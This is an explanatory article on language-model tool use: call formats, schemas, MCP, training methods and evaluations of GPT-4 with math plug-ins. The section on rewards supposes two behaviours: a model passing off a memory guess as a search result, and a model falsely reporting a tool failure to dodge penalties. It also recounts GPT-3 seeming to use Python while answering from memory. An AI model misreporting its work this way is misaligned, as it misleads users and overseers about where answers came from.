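# Tool use by language models, and whether reliable tools can make an unreliable model reliable

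## What happens when a language model uses a tool

In tool use, also known as tool calling or function calling, a large language model uses another program, such as a calculator, a search engine, a code interpreter or a database, for part of a task. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and ordinary software runs the program and adds the output to the text from which the model continues. Developers adopted tool use because language models compute some things badly and lack information about others. The model still decides whether to call the program, what to send it and how to interpret the output. Researchers therefore disagree about how far reliable tools can make up for a model's errors.

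### Why models need tools

A language model produces text one token at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, or a small group of digits. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This works well for prose but badly for long sums. In school addition, the carries run from right to left, but the model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for every carry before it has written any of the lower digits.

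*AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of 2025 on adding two numbers of equal length and writing just the answer, with a hundred problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits. Without a tool, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already got a noticeable share of the problems wrong at 20 digits. Most of the mistakes came from misaligning the numbers or mishandling a carry where a column summed to 9 or 10. Accuracy also depended on how numbers were split into tokens. GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left, and it scored better when their length was a multiple of three.

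Multiplication is harder still. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), most models solve over 90% of three-digit multiplications without writing out any reasoning, but even frontier models fail at five-digit ones under the same condition. Writing out the steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, helps because the model can read back its intermediate results. Wrong answers are also hard to spot because they can be close to the correct product. In *Close enough?* (2026), Bolton, Tilaye and Day gave nearly 17,000 multiplications to several small open models. When one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, got a product wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average.

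The other gap is in knowledge. A model answering from memory relies on its weights, the numbers set during training, and training stops at some date. *To Call or Not to Call* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B that gives its knowledge cutoff as June 2024 and the current date as 9 March 2026. The model needs an outside source for anything that happened in those 21 months.

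### One calculation, step by step

In *GPT-3 will ignore tools when it disagrees with them*, the blogger vgel gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, a word problem asking for the floor area of a room 1,065 metres wide and 88,675 metres long. The answer is 94,438,875 square metres. GPT-3 got this right with a calculator, but without one it wrote 945,937,500, about ten times too much.

Here is how the same problem would pass through a present-day system, in slightly shortened notation. Before the user's question arrives, the prompt already holds a description of the tool:

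```json
{"name": "calculator",
 "description": "Works out an arithmetic expression exactly.",
 "parameters": {"expression": "string"}}
```

Tool definitions are text like any other. OpenAI's developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that they go into the system message, the block of instructions ahead of the conversation, in a syntax the model was trained on. They take up room in the prompt, and the developer pays for them.

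The question comes next, and the model starts to generate. It could begin an answer straight away. If it opts for the calculator, it writes a tool call:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "calculator",
 "arguments": {"expression": "1065 * 88675"}}
```

The arguments are the inputs that the model writes for the tool. The model has not yet calculated anything, but it has turned "floor area" into a multiplication and copied the right two numbers out of the question, neither of which a calculator can do.

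Now the harness takes over. The harness is the ordinary software around the model. It reads the call, runs the calculator on the expression, and adds the tool result to the text under the same identifier, so that results and calls stay matched when there are several:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "result": "94438875"}
```

The model then receives the whole text so far, including the description, question, call and result, and continues it: "The floor area of the room is 94,438,875 m²." It could have written another call instead, and on a longer task it may make many. It generates the final sentence token by token, just as it would an unaided answer. Because the correct digits are now in its input, the model is very likely to copy them, but nothing in the process forces the answer to match the result.

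GPT-3 followed the same loop from written instructions alone, using lines labelled "Action" and "Observation" instead of the structured notation. Current models learn the format in training, through methods ranging from the one used for Toolformer, an early system from 2023, to reinforcement learning.

### When the tool is a search engine

The loop is the same with a search engine, but the last step is harder. Wu and colleagues gave their models a search tool that returned up to five results, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. One question asked what the model knew about "CDA01". The model only had to search for those five characters, and the results were pages from sellers and the manufacturer for a current transformer, an electrical part made by Leviton. A summary of those pages would be a reasonably good answer if the user meant the transformer.

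Another question asked about "Sky Blue". Without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour, and a second model with web access judged every claim in its paragraph correct. With search switched on, the results were about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and Sky Blue FC, a women's team in New Jersey. The model wrote about football, and the share of correct claims fell to 58%. It also named the opponent in Coventry's first match at a new ground, although the retrieved snippets do not mention the opponent. The search engine had returned pages about real clubs, but the model misjudged whether they answered the question and reported them carelessly. Across the 500 names in the test, however, compulsory search raised this model's average score from 0.61 to 0.76.

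Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, is a form of tool use that dates from 2020. A developer cuts a collection of documents into passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software converts it the same way, finds the closest passages and puts them into the prompt before the model writes anything. In basic RAG the model neither decides to search nor words the query, so it can't make mistakes at those two steps. It can still misread the passages, though. In 2024 a Google search summary told users that the United States had had one Muslim president, Barack Obama; the source was a book chapter whose title posed the claim as a rhetorical question. Newer systems often let the model write its own queries, which makes retrieval an ordinary tool call.

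### Where the loop can go wrong

There are five points at which the loop can fail. Four belong to the model and one to the tool.

| Point in the loop | Belongs to | How the floor-area problem could fail there |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding to call | Model | It writes a product from memory |
| Choosing the tool | Model | It searches the web for the room |
| Writing the arguments | Model | It sends 1065 * 88765, with two digits swapped |
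| The tool's own working | Tool | The calculator crashes or returns a wrong product |
| Reading the result | Model | It drops a digit while copying the answer |

The error in the third row is the hardest to notice. The calculator would return 94,534,725, the exact product of the wrong numbers. This is only 0.1% away from the correct answer, and it would seem trustworthy to the user because it came from a calculator.

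The computer scientist Erik Meijer, in *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility*, collected real cases from models of early 2025. Asked to sum the numbers from 10 down to 0, a model with a calculator often did the sum itself. When it did call the calculator, it sometimes sent "10+9+8+...+1+0", which a calculator cannot evaluate because of the dots. When a setting forced the model to use the calculator, it responded to a question about the capital of the USA by computing 2 + 3. And when the calculator returned 0 for 1 + 2, the model ignored the result and correctly answered 3. Meijer counts this as a fault because the developer cannot depend on the model to use what the tool returns. But copying the result would have given a wrong answer, so a model that reads tool results well must sometimes reject them.

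Models given the same calculator can get very different results, depending on how well they do their own share of the work. Wu and colleagues gave models 1,000 problems, each of which was to square a number between 4 and 40 digits long. GPT-OSS-120B solved 11% of them unaided, under a length limit that left little room for written working, and 100% when it had to use the calculator. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from 2024, called the calculator on all 1,000 problems and got none right. Bie and colleagues found much milder failures in a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. It usually added its long numbers with a short Python script and did far better than any model without a tool. Its remaining errors came from skipping the script or miscopying the output, which are the first and last points in the table.

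### What a schema guarantees

Developers describe each tool with a schema, a formal statement of which arguments the tool takes and what type each must have, such as text, a number, or a choice from a fixed list. A harness can then reject any call that omits a required field or puts a word where a number belongs.

Constrained output prevents such calls. At each step, the software excludes every token that would break the schema, and the model chooses from the rest. OpenAI's earlier JSON mode made valid JSON more likely but did not enforce a particular schema. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* presented the stricter version in 2024, and the company now recommends always enabling it for tool calls.

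The guarantee means that the harness can parse the call and that every field has the right type, but not that the values are correct. The calculator's schema requires only a piece of text, so it accepts both "1065 * 88765" and Meijer's sum with the dots left in. OpenAI's guide acknowledges this problem for developers who supply their own grammars, where output can satisfy every rule and still be "semantically wrong".

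A tighter schema does help a little with meaning. If a weather tool accepts only "celsius" or "fahrenheit", the model cannot invent a third unit, though it can still pick the wrong one. OpenAI also advises developers not to ask the model for anything the application already has. If a customer has selected an order from a menu, the application's code should pass the order number directly to the refund tool, so that the model has no chance to get it wrong.

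### Connecting tools through a common protocol

Tools and models come from different companies, and each pairing used to need its own connecting code. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, replaced much of that code with a shared set of messages. Under the current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026), the harness requests a list of tools from a server, which returns their names, descriptions and schemas. To use a tool, the harness sends its name and the model's arguments, and the server returns the result. MCP's main software kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July announcement of that version (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

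The protocol has a standard way to report errors. If a user wants a flight and the model enters a departure date in the past, the server returns a result marked as an error, with an explanation, and the model can correct the date and try again. A failure reported this way is signalled. If the server returns last week's price as today's, the failure is unsignalled, because the result has no error mark and looks the same to the model as a success.

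Under MCP, the model still controls the calls, although the specification recommends that a person should always be able to refuse one. Since the July version, servers no longer keep track of a session through the protocol itself, so a shop that needs to remember a basket returns an identifier, which the model must copy into each later call. This gives the model another argument to get right, but the protocol's developers report that it works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and carry it from one tool to another.

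### Reliability

Reliability is how often the model, harness and tools together give a correct answer on the tasks people give them, including when a task is repeated. A flawless calculator therefore does not by itself make the system reliable.

A single success shows that a system can do a task, but its reliability also depends on how often it fails. Suppose a system solves a certain problem nine times in ten, and each try is independent of the others. Over five tries it will almost certainly succeed at least once, so someone demonstrating it could honestly say that it can solve the problem. But it will get all five right only 59% of the time, which is what matters to someone who runs it every day.

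The marking scheme can obscure the difference between the two. Bie and colleagues deliberately counted a reply as correct even if it gave the correct sum and then replaced it with a wrong one. This leniency suits a study of whether models can add, and it makes the low scores more striking, but a user who acted on the final answer would have the wrong number.

A model can also reach a correct answer in a way that won't work for other questions. vgel describes a session in which GPT-3 appeared to calculate the tenth Fibonacci number with Python, debugging its code as it went. The code had a bug and its output never reached the model, but GPT-3 gave the right number from memory. A test on that question alone would have recorded a successful tool call, and would have been a poor guide to how GPT-3 handled numbers it had not memorised.

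## How models are taught to call tools

GPT-3 could use a calculator from written instructions alone, but not reliably. Developers have since tried training models to fill in a calculator's inputs, putting worked examples in the prompt, training models on text that contains tool calls, and letting models practise with real tools while rewarding correct answers. Each method leaves gaps. A model can learn to make calls without learning when it needs one, or to reach correct answers without learning to report that a tool failed.

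### Filling in a calculator's inputs

*MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the company AI21 Labs, describes a design for connecting a language model to other programs. A small neural network, the router, sends each question to the module that suits it best. Some modules are language models, and others are ordinary programs such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database. If no module suits the question, the router sends it to a general language model.

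A language model can easily pass a question to another language model because both work with plain text, but a calculator needs an exact expression, so something has to turn "I lost one ball" into a subtraction. Karpas and colleagues tested whether a language model with 7 billion parameters could do this. They kept its weights fixed and trained only ten artificial tokens placed before every question, a method called prompt tuning. The calculator did all the arithmetic, so every wrong answer came from a wrong number or operation in the model's call.

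After training only on single-digit numbers, the model got every addition in the test right, up to nine digits. GPT-3 without a calculator got 80% of three-digit additions and 9% of five-digit ones right. But small changes in wording could sharply reduce accuracy. A model trained on sums in digits, such as "58 plus 12", got only 15.6% right when the numbers were written as words, although training on words carried over to digits almost perfectly. Another model, trained on each operation separately, solved 1% of problems that asked for the sum of one number and the product of two others.

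The researchers also tried putting ten worked examples in the prompt instead of training the model. This worked just as well as training when numbers were written in digits. When nine-digit numbers were written in words, the prompted model got no additions right, compared with 98% for the trained model. The researchers concluded that developers need to train and test the extraction of inputs separately for each module. Their test sentences came from a short list of templates, so even the near-perfect scores are weak evidence of how well the model would handle questions that people word freely.

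### Worked examples in the prompt

Worked examples were still attractive because a developer can add a tool in minutes by describing it and showing a few uses, which researchers call few-shot prompting. The best-known version is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. Suppose the question is which of two magazines is older. The model writes a thought saying it should look up both founding dates, then an action that searches for the first magazine. The harness adds the opening sentences of that magazine's Wikipedia page as an observation. The model notes the year in a new thought, searches for the second magazine, compares the years and ends with an action that gives the answer.

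Yao and colleagues used PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, without training it further. Six examples in the prompt taught it the format for HotpotQA, a set of questions that draw on at least two Wikipedia passages. Three were enough for FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim. On FEVER, the model scored 60.9% with access to Wikipedia and 56.3% with a chain of thought alone, but on HotpotQA it scored 27.4% with Wikipedia and 29.4% with a chain of thought alone.

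To find out why, the researchers read 50 failed HotpotQA attempts made with access to Wikipedia and 50 made without it. Invented facts or reasoning appeared in 56% of the failures without access and in none of those with it. Of the failures with access, 47% were reasoning errors, including repeating the same thought and action in a loop, and in another 23% the search had found nothing useful.

The highest scores came from combining the two methods, with the harness switching between them by a fixed rule rather than leaving the choice to the model. On FEVER, the model first answered from memory several times, and the harness turned to Wikipedia only if no answer made up at least half of the samples, which raised the score to 64.6%. On HotpotQA, the model started with Wikipedia and fell back on memory if it ran out of steps, which gave a score of 35.1%.

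### Toolformer

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, had a model write its own training examples from a handful of demonstrations per tool. They started with ordinary web text and GPT-J, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters. They assumed that a tool call is worth making if its result helps the model predict the text that follows. The procedure has four steps.

1. The prompt shows the model a few texts with calls inserted and asks it to do the same for a new text. At each position, the model gives some probability to starting a call. The software picks the positions where this probability exceeds a threshold, up to a maximum number, and samples several calls at each.
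2. The software runs every call and records the result.
3. A filter discards the calls whose results do not help enough with the text that follows.
4. The software inserts the surviving calls and results into the texts, and the model trains on them by predicting the next token as usual.

The filter relies on a loss, a number that is lower when the model predicts the text better:

L(z) = −(w₀ ln p₀ + w₁ ln p₁ + w₂ ln p₂ + w₃ ln p₃ + w₄ ln p₄)

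z is whatever the software puts in front of the text, which may be nothing. p₀ is the probability the model gives to the first token after the call's position, p₁ is the probability it gives to the next token, and so on. The weights w₀ to w₄ are 1/3, 4/15, 1/5, 2/15 and 1/15. Later tokens have no weight, so a result must help the model predict these first five tokens.

The software keeps a call only if

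L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ

where L⁺ is the loss when z is the call together with its result. L⁻ is the smaller of two other losses, one with nothing in front of the text and one with the call but no result. The threshold τ sets how much the result has to help. Including the call without its result in L⁻ matters because the wording of a call can itself hint at what comes next, and the filter should credit only the tool's contribution.

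For example, the model might propose the calculator call 14 / 35 just before "40" in the sentence "The class has 35 pupils, and 14 of them (40%) walk to school." The calculator returns 0.4. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity the other four tokens add 0.16 to the loss in every case.

| What stands in front of the text | Probability of "40" | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 1.16 |
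| The call without its result | 0.08 | 1.00 |
| The call with its result | 0.80 | 0.23 |

L⁻ is 1.00, the smaller of the first two losses, and L⁺ is 0.23. The difference is 0.77, so the call is kept at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 1.0. A higher threshold leaves much less training data. After processing more than a million documents, Schick and colleagues had 3,680 texts with calculator calls at a threshold of 0.5 and 994 at 1.0.

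In the real data, a question about the length of the Nile scored 2.08 because the answer matched the figure in the text. In a sentence that mentioned 85 patients and "(23%)", the model proposed dividing 85 by 23, a useless call that scored −0.02. The filter was not perfect. For a web page promising a "fast train to success", a search that returned an article about a pop song still scored 0.92. The filter also measures agreement with the text, which may itself be wrong. If the sentence about pupils had contained a miscalculated figure of 45%, the calculator's correct answer of 0.4 would have been less useful for predicting it, and the call might well have failed the test.

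Toolformer had five tools: a calculator for the four basic operations, a question-answering system, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator into English, and a calendar that gave the date. The table compares it with the original GPT-J and with GPT-3, which had about 25 times as many parameters and no tools.

| Test | Tool that Toolformer mostly used | GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
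| ASDiv (maths word problems) | Calculator | 7.5% | 40.4% | 14.0% |
| SVAMP (maths word problems) | Calculator | 5.2% | 29.4% | 10.0% |
| T-REx (statements with a missing fact) | Question answering | 31.9% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Natural Questions (general knowledge) | Wikipedia search | 12.8% | 17.7% | 22.6% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Wikipedia search | 43.9% | 48.8% | 65.9% |

Toolformer, which was built on a small model from 2021, easily beat a much larger model on math problems when it could use a calculator. It still got about 60% of the ASDiv problems wrong. It could make only one call per problem, and it had to work out which calculation the problem required. The search engine helped less than the calculator, partly because it often returned poor matches and Toolformer could not reword its query and try again.

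The model also had not fully learned when to call a tool. In the main tests, the software started a call whenever the opening marker was among the ten most likely next tokens, even if another token was more likely. Under this rule, Toolformer used the calculator on nearly all the maths problems. On WebQS, another set of general-knowledge questions, it made a call for every question under this rule, but for only 8.5% of them when the software always chose the most likely token.

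### Google's test of few-shot tool use

By 2023, researchers had published many ways of prompting models to use tools, and most reported better results. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues suspected that the comparisons were unfair in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies* (2023). A typical study used one model and one set of examples, and its baseline was often the same prompt with the tool switched off, which may not be the best way for a model to work without a tool.

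The team, mostly from Google, ran 342 experiments. They compared five strategies for using tools across four models, four datasets, and prompts with three, five or seven examples. The tools were Google Search for factual questions and a calculator for arithmetic. Each experiment with GPT-3 produced 250 answers, and those with the other models generally produced 500.

In 10 of the 16 pairings of model and dataset, a method without tools had the best average score. The table shows results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with five examples. In the second column, the model saw examples of calculator calls but had to write the calculator's output itself.

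| Model | No tool, chain of thought | No tool, imitating the calculator | Calculator called while answering | Calculator used to check each step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58.0% | 54.0% | 52.4% | 58.4% |
| Flan-PaLM-540B | 70.8% | 72.6% | 61.8% | 70.4% |
| Flan-PaLM-62B | 46.2% | 47.8% | 47.8% | 44.0% |
| Flan-UL2-20B | 27.2% | 5.6% | 26.2% | 25.8% |

The last row shows how much the baseline matters. Flan-UL2-20B seems to do almost five times better with the real calculator than when it imitates one, but no better than with an ordinary chain of thought. The calculator beats both baselines only for GPT-3, by one answer out of 250.

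The models used the tools in more than 70% of cases for every strategy. Jacovi and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers and found that most came from bad input to the tool. In about 80% of the wrong answers from calculator tasks, the model had given the calculator the wrong input, and in the rest it had drawn the wrong conclusion from a correct result. For search, about 60% of the errors came from bad queries, 10% from bad search results and 30% from bad conclusions. Using tools also took five to ten times as many tokens in the prompt and two to five times as many in the answer.

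A calculator could do little to improve results on these datasets. The larger models did no worse on problems with bigger numbers, so arithmetic was probably not what held them back. A calculator helped a more recent model far more on the squaring problems described earlier, where the numbers were much longer. The study's conclusion is fair for models from 2022 and 2023 that were prompted to use tools on school-level problems and general questions, but it does not cover models trained to use tools. *Few-shot tool-use doesn't really work (yet)* (Jacovi, 2024) called such training a more promising route.

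### Training on recorded calls

The simplest kind of training is imitation, a form of supervised fine-tuning. A developer collects records of tasks in which the model, or a stronger one, called tools and reached the right answer, then trains the model to reproduce them. Yao and colleagues tried this with 3,000 successful ReAct records. Before fine-tuning, PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters did worse with ReAct than with any of the three alternatives. After fine-tuning, ReAct was the best of the four, and the 8-billion-parameter model did better than the 62-billion-parameter model had done with any prompting method.

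A record contains text that the model should learn to write and text that it should only read. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, give the usual way of separating the two:

Loss = −(1 / Σδⱼ) × Σ δⱼ ln P(xⱼ | all earlier tokens)

The sums run over every token xⱼ in the record. The mask δⱼ is 1 for the reasoning, code and answers that the model should write, and 0 for the question and the interpreter's output. Without the mask, the model would also be trained to write output that the interpreter should supply.

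A model trained to imitate successful tool use can learn to call tools more often without learning when to call them. In *Self-Training Large Language Models for Tool-Use Without Demonstrations*, Luo, Gema and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, attempt questions with a calculator, a Wikipedia search and a translator. They then trained the model on the attempts that used a tool and reached the correct answer. On GSM8K, its rate of tool use rose from 7.2% to 75.2%, but its accuracy fell from 64.2% to 48.6%. Every training example contained a tool call, so none showed the model when to answer without one.

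The researchers then added correct attempts made without a tool. Accuracy recovered to 64.6%, but tool use fell to 5.1%, below its starting level. The mixed training helped most clearly on PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects, raising accuracy from 34.2% to 35.7%. The model could already answer many of the other questions from memory, so a tool helped less.

Choosing records by their final answer can also let in bad tool use. GPT-3's Fibonacci session would pass this filter and become an example of good tool use, even though its code was broken and the right number came from memory.

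### Rewarding the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts at problems instead of copying examples, so nobody has to write down which calls it should make. During each attempt, the harness runs the model's calls and inserts the results, and a program then scores the outcome. Training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely.

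In *ReTool*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to use a Python interpreter on competition mathematics. They first trained it to imitate written solutions in which an automatic process had replaced the hand calculations with code and its output. The process dropped any solution whose final answer was wrong. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for a correct final answer, −1 for anything else, and nothing extra for code that ran successfully.

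On AIME, a US high-school math competition, the model solved 26.7% of the 2024 problems before training, 40.9% after imitation and 67.0% after reinforcement learning. A version trained without the interpreter reached 40.0% despite more than twice as many training steps. This comparison makes the result convincing because it separates the benefit of the tool from that of extra practice. An AIME year has only 30 problems, so the exact percentages depend a lot on which problems came up, but the gap is large.

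Payoungkhamdee and colleagues repeated the recipe on three smaller models. The table shows the share of AIME 2024 problems that each model solved.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (Feng and colleagues) | 26.7% | 40.9% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.1% | 15.8% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.1% | 13.3% | 32.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8% | 40.8% | 67.5% |

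Reinforcement learning brought the largest gain for every model. Imitating the records slightly hurt Qwen3-8B, which had already had extensive training in reasoning, and its answers became much shorter. The replication has no version without the interpreter, so the gains from better tool use can't be separated from those from more practice at mathematics.

Many of these systems use a method called group relative policy optimisation. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt gets a score relative to the others:

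A = (R − average R in the group) / standard deviation of R in the group

Suppose two of eight attempts are correct. The average reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87, so each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's score. If a correct attempt includes a pointless call or a misread result, training encourages those too. The method relies on such mistakes appearing more often in wrong attempts than in correct ones, so that training discourages them overall across many problems.

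Training for search works the same way. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) let small models search repeatedly, up to a limit, and rewarded them only if the final answer exactly matched the reference. It masked the retrieved passages for the same reason that others mask code output. Across seven sets of questions, average scores were 41% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model and 20% higher for a 3-billion-parameter one than with methods that retrieve documents without this training. These are relative gains, so 41% would take a score of 30 to about 42. *ReSearch* (2025) also uses reinforcement learning to train models to search, without labelled examples of reasoning.

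Exact matching works only for short answers, such as a number or a name. For open-ended answers, *Tool-R1* (2025) uses a small language model as the judge. This widens the range of tasks, but the reward now depends on another model that can make mistakes.

### What a correct answer leaves unrewarded

A reward for the final answer gives a model no reason to avoid unnecessary calls, since they don't lower the reward. By the end of Feng and colleagues' training, about 98% of the model's answers contained code. That suits competition mathematics, but the model would have earned the same reward for using code on problems that didn't need it. The reward also doesn't cover how a model behaves when it lacks the right tool. Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) found in *The Reasoning Trap* that training of this kind doubled a small model's reward on tool tasks but also increased its calls to missing or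 unsuitable tools.

The problem is clearest when a call fails. Suppose a search returns an error, and the model can either answer from memory or report the failure without answering. Let p be the chance that its memory is right. Under Feng and colleagues' scoring, answering from memory scores p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1), or 2p − 1, on average. Reporting the failure scores −1, the same as a wrong answer. Guessing has the higher average score whenever p is above zero, even if the guess is right only one time in a hundred. The score is also the same whether the model admits it guessed or presents the guess as a search result.

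This reward can still teach a model to recover from an error. Feng and colleagues passed the interpreter's error messages back to the model. During training, the model began to notice faulty code, fix it and run it again, because working code more often led to a correct answer. But the interpreter had reported these errors, and the model would have had nothing to react to if an error had produced no message.

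If the model scored 0 instead of −1 for reporting that a tool had failed, guessing would raise its expected score only when the guess was more likely than not to be right. But the scorer would have to check that the tool had failed. Otherwise, the model could avoid losing points on hard questions by falsely reporting a failure.

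## The case that a reliable tool cannot fix an unreliable model

Training can make a model better at using a calculator, but the model still writes the sums that the calculator works out. Some critics therefore argue that no tool, however accurate, can make the whole system reliable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this argument in 2023, when OpenAI first connected GPT-4 to outside programs.

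### Two gaps that the tools left open

OpenAI offered two mathematics plug-ins for GPT-4. Wolfram Alpha combines software for symbolic mathematics with large databases of scientific facts, and Code Interpreter let GPT-4 write and run Python programs. In *Getting GPT to work with external tools is harder than you think*, Marcus and Davis accepted that with either plug-in, GPT-4 could reliably multiply two 8-digit numbers, evaluate a definite integral or work out the ratio of the Earth's mass to that of the star Betelgeuse. But it still could not reliably solve word problems, even when the maths and science in them were simple.

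They attributed this to two gaps. GPT-4 and the plug-ins both lacked the everyday knowledge and reasoning needed to turn a word problem into the right calculation, and GPT-4 did not reliably understand how to use the plug-ins. The second gap seemed partly fixable. OpenAI or Wolfram could improve the connection, and a developer could run each problem several times and take the most common answer. They considered the first gap more fundamental. A language model predicts likely words and Wolfram Alpha manipulates symbols, and they thought neither has the understanding needed to apply mathematics to the real world.

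Neither author opposed giving tools to models. Both had argued for years that neural networks should be joined to symbolic programs in hybrid systems, and they regarded the plug-ins as a crude version of such a system. "We don't claim that this problem is unsolvable", they wrote, though they thought a solution might need major innovation.

### GPT-4 on 105 new problems

Their evidence came from a study Davis had run with Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave at OpenAI. Aaronson, in *Testing GPT-4 with math plugins*, called it an "adversarial collaboration" because he was excited about language models and Davis was often sceptical of OpenAI's claims. Davis and Aaronson (2023), in *Testing GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha and Code Interpreter plug-ins*, wrote 105 problems before either had used GPT-4 with the plug-ins, then read every answer themselves.

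Davis wrote 32 "Arbitrary Numerical" problems, which are like tedious homework, such as finding the angle between Sirius and the Sun as seen from Vega. He also wrote 53 "Calculation-Free" questions, which a person with a map and an encyclopedia could answer without pencil and paper, such as what an astronaut on the Moon would see during an eclipse. Aaronson's 20 "Motivated Numerical" problems are questions a curious person might actually ask, such as how long it would take to send a human genome over WiFi.

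| Problem set | GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha | GPT-4 with Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary Numerical (32) | 8.25 | 10 |
| Calculation-Free (53) | 30.7 | 34.2 |
| Motivated Numerical (20) | 14.3 | 13.8 |

Random guessing would score 22.6 on average on the Calculation-Free set, so GPT-4 was not far above chance on questions that the researchers considered easy. Twelve of these questions name three cities in the Americas and ask whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise on a map. GPT-4 called Wolfram Alpha for all twelve and got five right, one fewer than guessing would give on average. With Code Interpreter available, it made no calls on these questions and got nine right. Twelve questions are too few to show that Wolfram Alpha made GPT-4's answers worse, but calling it clearly did not make them reliable.

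The scores are weak evidence of how often GPT-4 would be right on other problems. Davis and Aaronson called the absolute numbers meaningless in themselves because the choice of problems was arbitrary. They also ran most problems only once. The study's records of what GPT-4 sent to each plug-in and what came back are more useful, because they often show where an answer went wrong.

### Where the answers went wrong

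GPT-4 with the Wolfram Alpha plug-in scored zero on 23 of the 32 Arbitrary Numerical problems. Davis and Aaronson labelled eight of these answers "misunderstood problem" and eight "wrong analysis", and three more used a wrong formula. They warned that the line between the first two labels is vague, but in all 19 cases they put the main error in how GPT-4 turned the question into mathematics, a step the plug-in was not meant to handle.

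Davis and Aaronson (2024), in *"Arbitrary Numerical" Science Problems*, give a simple example in which someone pours 200 cubic centimetres of water into a cylinder, then puts in a stone cube with 4 cm sides. The task is to find the height of the water. The cube raises it to 5.25 cm. GPT-4, using Wolfram Alpha, subtracted the cube's volume from the water's and answered 2.72 cm, which is lower than the water level before the cube went in.

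A tool will also evaluate the wrong formula without returning an error. One of Aaronson's questions in *"Motivated" Numerical Science Problems* (Aaronson and Davis, 2023) was how high an aeroplane would have to fly for a passenger to notice 10 degrees of the Earth's curvature. The paper gives the answer as 98.4 km. GPT-4 sent an unsuitable formula to Wolfram Alpha, which evaluated it correctly. GPT-4 then reported a height of about 66,728 km, roughly a sixth of the way to the Moon.

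GPT-4 sometimes did calculations itself instead of using the tool it had. One problem asks when the balance of a bank account that pays 10% interest will overtake that of an account that pays 5% but receives $500 a year. With Wolfram Alpha, GPT-4 gave the correct answer, 2053. With Code Interpreter, it wrote no code and worked out the balances year by year in its reply. It stopped at 2005 because it treated $1,449.46 as more than $1,823.26.

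GPT-4 also made calls that Wolfram Alpha could not process. Wolfram's language reserves the letter E for a mathematical constant, but GPT-4 used it for energy and got an error message. It switched to another name, then used E again two calls later. On a problem about twin stars, it found the correct distance in metres but failed in eight calls to convert it to astronomical units, which takes one division. On a question about the order of historical events, it called Wolfram Alpha 40 times for the date of the Hundred Years' War, which GPT-4 without plug-ins can give from memory, and then gave up.

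Marcus and Davis also reported a few cases in which GPT-4 misinterpreted or rejected a correct answer from the plug-in. One clear misinterpretation involved the probability that a certain kind of random matrix is invertible. Wolfram Alpha returned an exact fraction with more than 1,500 digits above and below the line. GPT-4 shortened it to a fraction equal to about 0.289, which is correct, but then described this as "a very small number, close to zero".

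The best-known refusal to accept a tool's result is a less clear example, because GPT-4 was right to distrust the result, even though the true answer happened to be infinite. Aaronson's favourite problem is to find the average wavelength of photons whose energies follow a given distribution. In his account, GPT-4 set up the integral perfectly, sent it to Wolfram Alpha, and kept apologising for the result as if it were a mistake. In the transcript, however, GPT-4's call divided by the integral where it should have multiplied. Wolfram Alpha returned "ComplexInfinity", with warnings that it had evaluated the integral as 0 and then met an infinite expression. According to the researchers' note, this reply does not mean that the integral diverges.

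### Is a 100-digit number prime?

Another of Aaronson's problems asks for the approximate probability that a randomly chosen 100-digit number is prime. By the prime number theorem, there are about n / ln n primes below a large number n. The 100-digit numbers run from 10⁹⁹ to just below 10¹⁰⁰, so the probability is about

(10¹⁰⁰ / ln 10¹⁰⁰ − 10⁹⁹ / ln 10⁹⁹) / (10¹⁰⁰ − 10⁹⁹)

GPT-4 recalled the theorem, derived this expression and sent it to Wolfram Alpha without a mistake. The expression comes to about 0.0043, so roughly one in 230 of these numbers is prime. But GPT-4 had not asked for a decimal, and Wolfram Alpha returned an exact expression, with hundreds of zeros written out and the logarithms left in place. GPT-4 then stated that the probability was about 1.01 × 10⁻²², which is too small by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁹.

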